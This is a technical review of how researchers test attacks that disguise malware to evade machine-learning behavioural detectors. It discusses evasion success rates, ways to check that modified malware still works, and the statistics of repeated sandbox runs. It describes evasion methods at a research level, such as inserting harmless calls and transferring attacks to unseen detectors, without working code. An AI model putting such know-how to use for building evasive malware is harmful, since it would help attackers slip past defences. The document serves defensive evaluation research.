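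Those 73 runs came from the narrowest setting in the study. The researchers used the single-trace attack with a 5% limit and counted only files to which the attack could add about six to nine different calls, or 2% to 3% of the roughly 300 that Cuckoo records. With no more than five runs per file, the 73 runs required at least 15 files, and there may not have been many more. Runs of the same file tend to resemble each other, so 73 runs provide less information than 73 separate files would.

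Across all files at the same limit, the same attack succeeded in 59.9% of runs. In the narrow group, the multi-trace attack succeeded in 80 of 90 runs, or 89%. The 98.6% is the highest of 14 rates that the researchers calculated for different attacks, limits and groups of files. It is likely to be partly due to chance, especially because it comes from the smallest group.

Chance probably does not fully explain the result. At the 20% limit, the single-trace attack also did better in the narrow group (85%) than across all files (57%). Digregorio and colleagues suggest that variation has less effect when fewer calls are available. Files that import few of the monitored functions may also be simpler programs that behave more consistently. The result is plausible for a small class of malware, but it poorly represents the attack's overall performance.

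The total of 73 is not a multiple of five, and neither are several of the other totals. Some runs must be missing, and the paper does not explain why. If the researchers discarded runs with empty traces, the success rates leave out cases in which the modified malware did nothing.

### A detector the attacker had not seen

Digregorio and colleagues then tested the modified files on a different detector, which the attacker had no access to. This detector uses the arguments of each call, such as a file name, as well as the call itself. They had fitted the attacks to the original detector, so this test shows whether the attacks transfer.

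The new detector could not reliably identify the unmodified malware in either of two collections at the threshold its developers recommended, which corresponds to a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. The researchers therefore used seven lower thresholds, with FPRs from 10% to 32.5% and true positive rates from 95.8% to 99.2%. At each threshold, they attacked only samples that the detector had flagged in all five original runs.

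The single-trace attack evaded detection in 47.0% to 51.1% of new runs, and the multi-trace attack in 48.6% to 63.4%. An attacker could therefore evade this detector about half the time without knowing how it worked. Apart from the five-run filter, the researchers again report no controls, such as separate repeat runs of the originals or random additions.

The FPRs are far too high for ordinary use, and it isn't clear how well the attacks would work at a practical threshold. A stricter threshold makes any given file easier to disguise, but it leaves only the files with the highest malware scores to attack. As the FPR fell from 32.5% to 10%, the number of runs available for the single-trace attack dropped from 309 to 115.

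The success rates show no clear trend over that range. The highest was 63.4%, from 82 runs at an FPR of 17.8%. At an FPR of 10%, the multi-trace attack evaded detection in 33 of 57 runs (57.9%), and those runs may come from only 12 files. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

### What earlier researchers scored

*Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, the 2017 study mentioned earlier, shows that researchers can run thousands of modified files without measuring how often those files evade detection. Its success rates come from altered recordings of 18,000 malware samples, each originally recorded in Cuckoo for two minutes. The altered recordings succeeded between 69.7% and 100% of the time, depending on the type of detector. These rates are averages of three runs, apparently of the attack algorithm rather than the malware, since the malware recordings stayed the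 same.

The researchers then produced the modified files and ran them in the sandbox to check that they still worked. This gave them 18,000 new traces, but they report the detector's verdict on only one, from a modified copy of the WannaCry ransomware. The detector classified it as benign while the program encrypted files. They could have calculated a success rate for all 18,000 files without any more sandbox time.

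It is hard to tell what that rate would have been. If the files reproduced their original calls as perfectly as the study reports, and the added calls were in the right places, the new traces would have matched the altered recordings, so the detector would have given the same verdicts. The researchers had removed samples that appeared to check for a sandbox or had very short traces, which would have reduced the variation but probably not eliminated it.

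These detectors divided each trace into windows of 140 calls and flagged the program if they classified any window as malicious. The traces averaged about 100,000 calls, or roughly 700 windows. A modified program could therefore behave almost exactly as it had when recorded and still be caught because of one window that differed.

The researchers acknowledged that a program's calls would differ between operating systems and configurations, but assumed that detectors learned features that stay the same. Later results from Kaya and colleagues on sandboxes and endpoints give good reason to doubt that assumption.

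Digregorio and colleagues applied the 2017 attack to recordings and tested it against their newer detector. With a 20% limit on added calls, it succeeded 64.9% of the time, compared with 97.4% for their own method. They did not run files modified with the 2017 attack, so their study can't show how often it would still succeed if the files were run again.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still often test behavioural detectors on altered recordings. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) defines adversarial samples for these detectors as behaviour logs, which attackers typically produce by inserting harmless activity or replacing suspicious actions. *Agentic SABRE* (2026) applies simulated evasion to RanSMAP, a public dataset of storage and memory activity from ransomware and ordinary programs. Its detection rate falls from 87.9% to 81.7% when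 the simulation slows encryption the most. These tests do not show whether a real program would produce the altered data each time it ran.

The practice is similar in the related field of intrusion detection, where detectors look for attacks in graphs of activity on a computer or network. *ProvAgent* (2026) and *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) use an existing method to insert harmless-looking activity into recorded graphs. Both report that their detectors hold up well, but a live attacker would have to create that activity on a real system.

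*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) tests a type of model that takes sandbox reports as input and is used in a commercial antivirus product. It considers only changes to the report that an attacker could cause by modifying the program, which is more realistic than allowing any change. Repeatedly retraining the model on the resulting attacks reduced the attack success rate from about 100% to about 0%. This protection applies to the changes the researchers considered, and a program's ordinary variation from run to run could alter its report in other ways.

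Some researchers do not test attacks on behavioural detectors. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) evaluates systems that combine static and behavioural detectors, but uses only attacks designed for static ones. The behavioural stage rarely caught files that had evaded the static stage, so the researchers argue that attackers would do best to concentrate on the static stage. Using only static attacks is reasonable for comparing whole systems, but it does not show how well the behavioural stage would withstand a direct attack, and the researchers expect their robustness figures to be somewhat optimistic as a result.

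In *Evasive Ransomware Attacks Using Low-level Behavioral Adversarial Examples*, Hirano and Kobayashi (2025) built a version of the Conti ransomware with adjustable encryption behaviour and ran it with 24 combinations of settings. Their detector, trained on RanSMAP, monitors storage and memory activity from beneath the operating system. It caught between 64% and 98% of the traces, depending on the settings.

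In the headline result, the detection rate fell from 98% to 64%. However, both figures are for modified versions of the ransomware. The 98% is the highest rate among the 24 combinations, not the result of a control with unmodified ransomware. The average over all 24 was 88%. Because 64% is the lowest of many results, it may be partly due to luck, and new runs with the same settings would show whether the rate stays that low.

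Hirano and Kobayashi's mathematical description of the problem comes close to including run-to-run variation. They write the change in the detector's input as

$$\epsilon_{i,j} = \mathcal{E}(S_i, V_j),$$

where $S_i$ is a version of the source code and $V_j$ is the environment, including the computer's processor and network speed. The same code can therefore have different effects on different machines. But the formula gives only one result for each combination of code and environment, so it has no place for differences between repeated runs on one machine. The experiment used a single type of computer, and the researchers leave other environments to future work.

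They also tested every combination with five separately trained versions of the detector and added up the verdicts. All 24 detection rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit ten traces each judged by five detectors. Without figures for each trace, readers can't tell whether some runs consistently evaded detection or the five detectors disagreed about the same runs.

In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) ran eight variants of an adaptive program three times each against a live defence. One variant survived two of its three runs, and each of the other seven survived either all three or none.

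No published study appears to have directly measured how much single-run testing inflates the success rate of attacks on behavioural malware detectors. Digregorio and colleagues' results show how success differs between altered recordings and new runs, but not between one new run and several. Their five verdicts per file would be enough for a first estimate. They could count how many files evaded detection in the first new run, in any of the five, and in all five, then compare those numbers with the same counts for the unmodified files.

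## How can one tell whether modified malware still works?

Modified malware still works if it does what the original would have done in the same circumstances. No general method can decide this from the two files. Given any program A, one could write a program that runs A and then deletes a file, and another that only runs A. The two behave differently exactly when A finishes, so a method that could compare them could also decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

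This rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular pair is equivalent. Such proofs are difficult for malware, so testers usually run the original and the modified file and compare their traces. Many then report the semantics preservation rate (SPR), the share of evading samples that they judge to behave like their originals. The rate depends heavily on the rule for judging two traces equivalent, and researchers have used very different rules.

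### Measuring the distance between two traces

A common measure is the edit distance, the smallest number of calls that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one trace into the other. In both *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* and *PhantomCall*, the researchers divide it by the length of the longer trace:

$$D(x,y) = \frac{\text{edit distance between } x \text{ and } y}{\max(|x|, |y|)}.$$

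The distance lies between 0, for identical traces, and 1. Suppose the original makes five calls: open, read, encrypt, write, close. A damaged version skips the encryption, so its distance from the original is 1/5, or 0.2. An intact version makes all five calls and then waits twice, so its distance is 2/7, or 0.29. The intact version is further from the original than the damaged one because the measure gives every call the same weight.

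Those two studies attack static detectors, and their modifications add no system calls, whereas attacks on behavioural detectors often add them. Lengthening a trace by 20% while preserving everything else already produces a distance of 0.17. Lengthening it by 120%, the loosest limit that Digregorio and colleagues tried, produces a distance of 0.55. The tester therefore has to remove the added calls before measuring the distance.

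The distance also depends on how far a program gets before the sandbox stops it. Suppose ransomware makes four calls for each file it encrypts, and it encrypts 1,000 files in one run but 600 in the next because the machine was busy. The traces then have 4,000 and 2,400 calls, and the distance is 0.4, although the program did the same thing both times.

### Exact matches and looser rules

*Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2017) uses the strictest published rule, which requires a modified sample to repeat the original calls in the same order and with the same return values. The comparison ignores calls that the attack added, provided they succeeded. All 18,000 of the paper's modified samples met this rule.

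A pass under this rule is good evidence that the file did the same things in both runs, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the modification changed its behavior, because unmodified malware often behaves differently from run to run. In Lindorfer and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of samples left different persistent changes across three runs in one sandbox, even though the comparison ignored the order of calls. If one intact sample in 1,000 failed by chance, the probability that all 18,000 would pass is about one in 66 million. Either something in the procedure removed the natural variation, or the comparison was looser than described.

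*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* allowed for some variation. The researchers tested each kind of modification separately on 100 benign programs, running each program three times before and three times after modification. The sandbox's reports listed the program's system calls, the processes it started, and any actions that matched known patterns. A modified program passed if at least two of these three features agreed by 95% or more with one of the original's reports. The researchers chose 95% so that unmodified programs would reliably match themselves.

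The results varied greatly with the tool that made the change. The researchers compared four tools, including their own, that can add a new section to a program file. After this modification, 4, 75, 85 or 98 of the 100 programs still worked, depending on the tool. The researchers' own tool offered ten kinds of modification, each of which left between 66 and 100 programs working. So it makes little sense to call a type of modification safe without testing the code that carries it out.

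Some of these scores may be too high, because the published pseudocode is looser than the written rule. The pseudocode adds up matches over all three modified runs and passes a program with two matches in total. A program that ran each time could pass by starting the right processes in two runs, even if its system calls never matched the original's.

Testing modifications one at a time makes faults easier to trace, but the attack in this study could apply up to 50 of them to one file. If one modification leaves 66% of programs working and another leaves 91% working, between 57% and 66% should still work after both, provided the two don't interfere with each other. Interference could lower that share. The benign programs also came from a fresh Windows installation, and malware is more likely to have an unusual file structure that a modification can damage.

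Digregorio and colleagues tested the finished malware and allowed for variation between runs in another way. They listed the calls and parameters that appeared in every non-empty trace from the original's five runs. The modified version passed if each listed item appeared in at least one of its own five runs. They used this rule to calculate their 89% pass rate, which they call a lower bound.

This rule works well with random file names, since a name that changes between runs never gets onto the list. However, the rule becomes easier to pass as the tester adds runs, because each extra run of the original can only shorten the list, and each extra run of the modified version may produce a listed call that was missing from its earlier runs.

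Suppose the payload appears in 70% of the original's runs. It then has only a 17% chance of appearing in all five. In the other 83% of cases, the payload isn't on the list, so the modified version can lose it and still pass. Or suppose the original's payload always works, while the modified version's works in 20% of runs. The modified version will pass 67% of the time with five runs and 99% with 20.

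The test becomes almost meaningless if the original crashes soon after starting in even one of its five runs, because the list then contains only start-up calls and nearly any modified file that starts will pass. The 89% is a lower bound only if the rule never passes a broken file. The researchers could find out how often intact files fail by running some originals ten times and comparing the first five runs with the last five.

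### One threshold for every sample

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* uses the malware's own variation between runs to decide how much difference to allow. The researchers ran every original twice in a sandbox and measured the distance between the two runs. A modified sample passed if its distance from the original was below the 99.5th percentile of these self-distances.

They tested a random 10% of the samples that had evaded detection. For their own attack, the SPR was between 91.7% and 93.5% across three static detectors, each at two false positive rates. For an earlier attack, MMO, it was between 39.2% and 50.8%.

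*PhantomCall* adopted the same method. It ran each modified sample once, compared that run with the first of two runs of the original, and used the second only to set the threshold. It tested up to 300 samples for each of six combinations of detector and false positive rate.

| Input to the static detector | SPR at a 0.1% false positive rate | SPR at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw bytes | 86.3% | 87.0% |
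| Structure of the code within and between functions | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| Which functions call which | 93.7% | 97.0% |

A threshold of this kind rarely fails a sample because of ordinary variation, since it is set so that only about 0.5% of the originals exceed it when compared with themselves. If the modified samples vary about as much as the originals, most of those that exceed the threshold have really changed. The 0.5% figure doesn't cover samples that failed because their traces were too short, and more of those failures could be due to chance.

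The causes of failure support this. In *PhantomCall*, 54 of the samples that failed for the first two detectors made at least 20 calls but differed too much from their originals. Of these, 52 carried extra data after the end of the program proper, and the modification had moved that data within the file. For the third detector, at a 1% false positive rate, all seven samples with short traces carried such data, compared with 22% of the samples that passed. Chance variation would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

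The threshold can allow far too much change. The text of *PhantomCall* describes it as based on each sample's own variability, but the formula pools all the samples. In a pool of 300, only one or two can lie above the 99.5th percentile, so the two or three most variable originals determine how much every other sample may change.

Suppose 297 originals have self-distances below 0.05 and the other three are at about 0.7, so the threshold is about 0.7. If a modified version of one of the stable samples makes only the first half of the original's calls, its distance from the original is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so it passes. That distance is at least ten times the original's self-distance, and the missing half of the calls could include the payload.

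A single run of the modified version also can't show how reliably it works. If modification leaves a payload working in only half of runs, a tester who runs it once has a 50% chance of seeing it work and counting the sample as fully preserved.

### Apps that install but do not run

Researchers who attack Android detectors have often accepted weaker evidence, such as a modified app that installs without an error. Scano and colleagues measured how much this matters by applying three increasingly strict checks to apps from several attacks. First, the app had to install. Then a program explored its screens in a fixed order for four minutes while the researchers monitored the phone's log for crashes and other faults. Finally, they checked whether the modified app had called every security-relevant function that the original had called. They used a physical phone because some malware avoids emulators.

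| Attack | Installed | No faults in the log | Called the same monitored functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scano and colleagues | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

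The second row shows why installation is poor evidence that an app still works. All 100 apps installed, but none of the 50 that the researchers tried to run started properly. The repairs fixed faults in the published attack software, so the row reflects that software more than the idea behind the attack. (For the third row, the text gives 38 apps instead of the table's 32.) Scano and colleagues could not get the ADE attack's software to produce any apps, so the ADE apps came from the attack's developers.

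Some intact apps probably failed the last check by chance, because it compared only one run of each version. But chance should affect every attack about equally, and only four apps failed in the first row, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 18 to 50 failures in the other rows.

The last check can also pass a broken app, because it tests only whether the app called a function, not how often or with what data. A modified app that should send stolen contacts by text message would pass even if it sent blank messages.

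### Comparing each sample with itself

A tester can avoid the pooled threshold by judging each sample against its own variation. This requires several runs of both versions. The tester measures the distance between every pair of runs and calculates

$$T = \text{average } D(\text{original}, \text{modified}) - \text{average } D(\text{original}, \text{original}).$$

If the modification had no effect on behaviour, $T$ should be close to zero, and the runs labelled "modified" are a matter of chance. The tester can therefore use a permutation test, reassigning the labels in every possible way and recalculating $T$ each time. The p-value is the share of these reassignments in which $T$ is at least as large as the observed value. It gives the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference.

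Suppose two original runs are 0.1 apart, and one modified run is 0.6 from the first and 0.7 from the second. Then $T$ is 0.55, which suggests damage, but the p-value is 1/3 because the tester can assign the label "modified" in only three ways. With this number of runs, the p-value can't be lower, however different the modified run is.

With five runs of each version, there are 252 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or 0.4%. It doubles if swapping the two groups gives a value of $T$ at least as large, which can happen when a broken file fails the same way every time. Five runs of each would be enough to detect the stable sample that lost half its calls and still passed the pooled threshold. If the tester applied a cut-off of 1/252 to 300 undamaged samples, about one would fail by chance. These figures assume that the tester alternated between the two versions,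 as in the control runs described earlier.

A high p-value doesn't show that a file still works, since the tester may have too few runs to detect the damage. Suppose the payload works in four of five original runs and two of five modified runs. If the modification did no damage, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 26% of the time, so the difference would not be statistically significant even though the payload worked half as often after modification.

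To claim that function is preserved, the tester needs an equivalence margin, the largest loss that still counts as preservation. For example, the tester might decide in advance to accept a drop of up to ten percentage points in how often the payload works. The modified version then passes only if the data rule out a larger loss, which they do not for the file in this example. This reverses the burden of proof, so a version tested with too few runs fails to show equivalence instead of passing. A handful of runs can rarely rule out a ten-point loss for one file, so the tester may have to apply the margin to the average over all samples.

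### Checking the test on broken files

A tester can find out how often a test misses damage by breaking some files on purpose and counting how many pass. Let $s$ be the share of working files that pass, $f$ the share of broken files that pass, and $q$ the pass rate for the modified malware. The formula given earlier for an imperfect functionality test, $q = sa + f(1-a)$, can then be solved for $a$, the true share that still work:

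$$a = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose the SPR is 92% and 99.5% of working files pass. If no broken files pass, about 92% of all the files work. If 60% of broken files pass, only 81% work. A reader who knows the SPR but not $f$ can't tell which case applies.

None of the malware tests described above appears to have included deliberately broken files, but MMO's poor result in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* gives a rough limit on how often such files pass. As long as working files pass at least as often as broken ones, the overall pass rate can't be lower than $f$, the share of broken files that pass. MMO's lowest pass rate was 39.2%, so at most 39% of the files it breaks pass the test. If the same limit applies to the newer attack, its SPR of about 92% means that between 88% and 92% of its files still work.

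That limit may not apply to other kinds of damage. A program that crashes at once is easy to recognise, but one that loses only its payload may leave nearly the same trace as the original. For example, a password stealer might make 2,000 calls, 40 of which send the passwords to a server. If a modification removes those 40, the distance is 0.02, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. The deliberately broken files should include some that have lost only the payload and some in which the payload works only part of the time.

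### Looking for the payload's effect

Testers can avoid some of these problems by checking directly for the harm the malware is supposed to do. For ransomware, they can place known files on the isolated machine and see whether the program encrypts them. For a password stealer, they can plant false passwords and see whether these reach a simulated server. Random names and reordered calls don't affect these checks. Each run gives a yes or no, which the tester can pair with the detector's verdict on that run.

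Rosenberg and colleagues did this only for the modified copy of WannaCry mentioned earlier, which still encrypted files. The encryption is stronger evidence that this copy works than the matching calls are, because a program can make the right calls and still fail to damage anything. But it comes from one run of one sample, and the other 17,999 passes were judged only by their traces.

Checks for a payload still need control runs, because the original's payload may also fail in some runs.

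The main drawback is that the tester has to know what each sample is supposed to do. This is practical for a few well-studied families, but much harder for thousands of unfamiliar files. Malware may also have several functions, and a program that still steals passwords may have lost the ability to record the screen. Comparing traces can reveal changes that the tester did not think to look for.

If the original malware never carries out its payload in the sandbox, neither checking for the payload nor comparing traces can show that the modified version works. The payload check makes this obvious, but the trace comparison may give a misleading pass. Two programs that start, find no server and exit will have very similar traces, even if the modification has broken all the code that would have run next.

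### Can the modification be correct by design?

Some researchers rely mainly on the design of the modification to preserve the malware's function. In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021) adapted tools that rewrite a program's instructions into an equivalent form. They aimed to keep the program's inputs, outputs and order of system calls the same.

A test covers only a few runs in a few environments, so it can easily miss a payload that activates on one date or on one version of Windows. If every step of the modification provably leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, that guarantee holds for every run. Natural variation between runs doesn't affect the proof, because the proof is about the code and doesn't rely on comparing traces.

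Modifications that should leave malware working often break it. MMO, which had an SPR of 39% to 51%, appears from its description to be the attack by Lucas and colleagues. Some of its failures may be due to how other researchers ran it, but a guarantee that depends on such details is of limited use to an evaluator. The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues adds code that never runs, so it should not affect the app. But Android checks even unused code when it loads an app, and the added code failed the check in all 50 apps.

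Malware also breaks the assumptions behind such designs. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* reports two main causes of failure, identified by manual inspection. Some samples kept data outside the standard parts of a Windows program file, and others did not follow the usual procedure for calling functions. A modification that is safe for any conventional program can damage either kind of sample.

A formal proof about the two finished files avoids some of these assumptions. *Verification of Functional Correctness of Code Diversification Techniques* (Jang, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2021) presents such a method for code diversification, a defense that gives copies of a program different internal layouts so that an attack designed for one copy is less likely to work on another. The method is meant to prove that the copies still do the same thing.

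Their method works on one function at a time:

1. It translates both versions from machine code into readable instructions and divides them into basic blocks.
2. It works out the effect of each block on the processor's registers and memory, using symbols in place of particular values.
3. It goes through the two versions side by side and checks that corresponding blocks have the same effect and lead to the same choices of next block. The new version may contain extra blocks that do nothing.
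4. If it finds a mismatch, it reports the location. Otherwise the two versions of the function are equivalent under the researchers' definition, whatever the input.

The researchers applied the method to 93 standard command-line programs altered with three diversification tools at various compiler settings. It proved 85,315 functions equivalent, counting each altered version separately, and found no errors. The researchers then inserted errors by hand for each type of diversification, and the method caught all of them. The malware tests lack this kind of sensitivity check.

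The method could not handle another 7,454 functions, about 8% of the total. Its average coverage ranged from 88% to 96% of functions, depending on the tool and compiler setting. That is impressive for a proof, but even a few missed functions matter when any one of them could contain the payload.

The gaps would probably be much larger for malware. The method can't follow jumps whose destination the program calculates as it runs, and it can't start unless it can translate the machine code correctly. Jang and colleagues add that obfuscated code would be harder to verify than diversified code, and malware authors often obfuscate their programs to hinder analysis. Even if every function were equivalent, a program that reads its own file could behave differently after modification because the file has changed.

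Even a complete proof would show only that the original and modified files behave alike under the same conditions. If the original's payload works in 30% of runs, the modified version's will too, but the tester still has to run the files to measure that rate.

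## How many runs are needed, and how certain is the result?

How many times a tester has to run each file depends on what the result should describe. A few runs per file are usually enough to estimate an attack's average success rate over many files. Showing that one file nearly always evades a detector takes 59 runs or more. Repeating runs removes only one source of chance, so the tester first has to know what else affects the result.

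### Where the variation comes from

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, splits the variance of a score into variance from the choice of questions and variance from the model giving different answers to the same question. In a malware test, the samples correspond to questions and the runs to answers. There are also at least three more sources of chance: the environment, the random choices an attack makes as it searches for a modification, and the random choices in training the detector.

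Suppose a tester uses $N$ samples, $E$ environments, $A$ repetitions of the attack and $D$ separately trained versions of the detector, and tries every combination, for a total of $R$ runs. If these sources act independently, the variance of the average success rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{E} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{A} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}.$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance from one source. The formula leaves out interactions, such as a sample that evades detection in only one environment. Each term shrinks only when the tester adds more of that source, so adding runs in a single sandbox does not reduce the $\sigma_E^2$ term.

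For example, suppose that the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 4.1 percentage points before counting the detector's training. If training the detector again typically shifts the success rate by 5 points, the standard error for this type of detector rises to 6.5 points. Averaging over four trained versions reduces it to 4.8. All four can judge the same traces, so this takes no extra sandbox time unless the attacker has to fit the attack to each version. If the question is about one finished product, variation from training doesn't count, and the standard error stays at 4.1 points.

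Averaging over environments is harder because testers rarely have many. With three sandboxes, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual two. Testers also choose sandboxes deliberately rather than at random, so reporting each one separately is often more useful. The three to seven machines that were enough for behaviour signatures may be too few to measure how much a verdict varies.

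### Why 500 runs are not 500 observations

Suppose a tester runs 100 modified samples five times each in one sandbox, with these results:

| Runs that evaded detection, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 23 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 36 |

Samples evaded detection in 285 of the 500 runs, or 57%. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.57 \times 0.43/500}$, or 2.2 percentage points. But most samples received the same verdict in nearly every run. Once a sample has evaded detection four times, a fifth run adds little information about malware in general.

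The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how much runs of the same sample resemble each other. Let $\mu$ be the average of the samples' evasion probabilities $p_i$. The variance of a single verdict is $\mu(1-\mu)$, which has two parts:

$$\mu(1-\mu) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between samples}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{between runs of one sample}}.$$

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in run outcomes that comes from differences between samples, $\rho = \mathrm{Var}(p_i)/[\mu(1-\mu)]$, where $p_i$ is the evasion probability of sample $i$ and $\mu$ is the mean of $p_i$ across samples. It is 0 if all samples have the same evasion probability and 1 if each sample either always evades or never does.

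Averaging $k$ runs of a sample divides only the second part by $k$, so the observed rate for one sample has variance $\mu(1-\mu)[\rho + (1-\rho)/k]$. Averaging over $N$ independent samples divides this by $N$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{Nk}\,\big[1 + (k-1)\rho\big].$$

The fraction is the variance for $Nk$ independent runs. The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the correlation increases the variance. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) describes its use in medical trials that assign whole groups, such as all the patients of a clinic, to the same treatment.

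In the example above, $\rho$ is about 0.6. With $k = 5$, the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.6 = 3.4$, so the 500 runs count as about 147 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.2 to 4.1 points, and the 95% interval widens from 53–61% to 49–65%.

More runs of the same samples would barely help. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, point out that as $\rho$ approaches 1, a trial needs many groups and the size of each group stops mattering. $N$ samples are never worth more than $N/\rho$ independent runs, however often each is run. For 100 samples with $\rho = 0.6$, the limit is 167 independent runs, and five runs per sample already provide the equivalent of 147.

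Treating repeats as independent can make a result look far too precise. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim et al., 2025) tested an AI agent on 53 questions, 64 times each, and 22.7% of its answers were correct. Treating all 3,392 answers as independent would give a margin of error of 1.4 points. The published margin, based on the average for each question, is 8.7 points.

The same correction applies to the tests by Digregorio and colleagues, in which the multi-trace attack did 18 points better than the single-trace attack at the 20% limit on added calls. We can't calculate $\rho$ from their published totals, but with five runs per file, the gap would be about 3.7 standard errors even if $\rho$ were 1. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of files and runs, although the two attacks may have suited different kinds of file.

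### Estimating the correlation

A tester with at least two runs per sample can estimate $\rho$ from two quantities. Let $M_b$ be $k$ times the variance of the samples' observed rates, and $M_w$ the average variance between runs of one sample. Then

$$\hat\rho = \frac{M_b - M_w}{M_b + (k-1)M_w}.$$

In the example, $M_b$ is 0.842 and $M_w$ is 0.098, so $\hat\rho$ is 0.60. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks for AI agents, uses a formula of the same form.

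Subtracting $M_w$ matters when there are few runs, because samples with identical evasion probabilities will still have different observed rates by chance. A tester who treats these differences as real will overestimate $\rho$. Mustahsan and colleagues use the variance of the observed rates without this correction. For one agent on the hardest questions, their estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64 runs.

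The $\rho$ of 0.6 in the example is only an illustration. Mustahsan and colleagues found values from 0.30 to 0.77 across different agents and benchmarks, so even within one field a tester can't safely borrow a figure from another test. With five runs per sample, these values give design effects from 2.2 to 4.1. Rutterford and colleagues note that estimates of $\rho$ are often very uncertain. Planning with a high value is cautious, though it can make a test larger than necessary.

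### Resampling whole samples

The cluster bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula for $\rho$. It imitates repeating the test with other samples by drawing from the existing ones at random, with replacement, and keeping all the runs of each sample together:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw N samples at random, with replacement
    for each drawn sample, take all k of its runs
    calculate and store the success rate
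sort the 10,000 stored rates
report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles
```

If the draw picks a sample twice, all its runs count twice. In the example, this would give an interval close to the 49–65% calculated above. Drawing individual runs from the pool of 500 would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 53–61%.

The same procedure works for the rate of working evasions, or for the difference between modified files and their controls, as long as each sample is redrawn together with its control runs. The tester doesn't also need to redraw the runs within each sample, because the differences between samples' observed rates already include run-to-run variation.

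This interval applies to malware similar to the samples tested. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that someone who cares only about a specific set of questions can ignore the chance involved in choosing them. For the 100 malware samples in the example, the standard error is then only 1.4 points, because only the runs would differ if the test were repeated. *PhysDesignBench* reports an interval of this kind, 0.305 to 0.326, calculated by resampling the three runs of each task while keeping the tasks fixed. Such an interval is useful for checking whether another laboratory can reproduce a result, but it would be too narrow for a claim about malware in general.

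### Samples from the same family

Malware samples may not be independent either, because many belong to the same family and share code. Let $m$ be the number of samples per family and $\rho_f$ the correlation between runs of different samples in one family. The design effect becomes

$$1 + (k-1)\rho + k(m-1)\rho_f.$$

If the 100 samples come from ten families of ten and $\rho_f$ is 0.2, the design effect rises from 3.4 to 12.4. The 500 runs then count as only 40 independent runs, and the standard error is 7.8 points. To include this effect in the bootstrap, the tester should draw whole families instead of individual samples.

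But even this interval will be too narrow if there are few families. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on maths questions, many of which were variants of the same template. The standard deviation of the score on 100 questions was 2.7 points when each question came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. The 95% intervals made by redrawing whole templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten.

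Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from separate pilot data and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. For average scores on the sets with repeated templates, these intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time. A malware tester could estimate the correlation from earlier tests of other families. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources, which here would be malware families.

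The size of the family effect is hard to guess. The correlation was 0.74 between variants of the same maths template but only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same software project. The error also depends on the total number of families. If only ten families are of interest and a test covers eight of them, its error is smaller than the formula suggests, because only two are missing. Qiu found that ignoring this kind of correction changed the predictions by 13% to 35%.

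### More samples or more runs?

If running a new sample takes no more resources than repeating a run, the best way to estimate an average is to run as many samples as possible once each. With 500 runs in total and $\rho = 0.6$, the standard error is 2.2 points for 500 samples run once, 2.8 for 250 run twice and 4.1 for 100 run five times. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for AI agents, and add that once the tester has used every available item, extra runs are the only option.

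But a new malware sample usually does cost more than a run. The tester has to check its label, confirm that the detector flags the original, and create the modified version. Let $c_s$ be the cost of preparing a sample and $c_r$ the cost of a run. A budget $C$ then pays for $N = C/(c_s + kc_r)$ samples, and the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{C}\,(c_s + kc_r)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

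Only two terms in the product of the last two brackets depend on $k$. They are $kc_r\rho$, which grows with more runs, and $c_s(1-\rho)/k$, which shrinks. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives $c_r\rho = c_s(1-\rho)/k^2$, so the best number of runs per sample is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_r}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$
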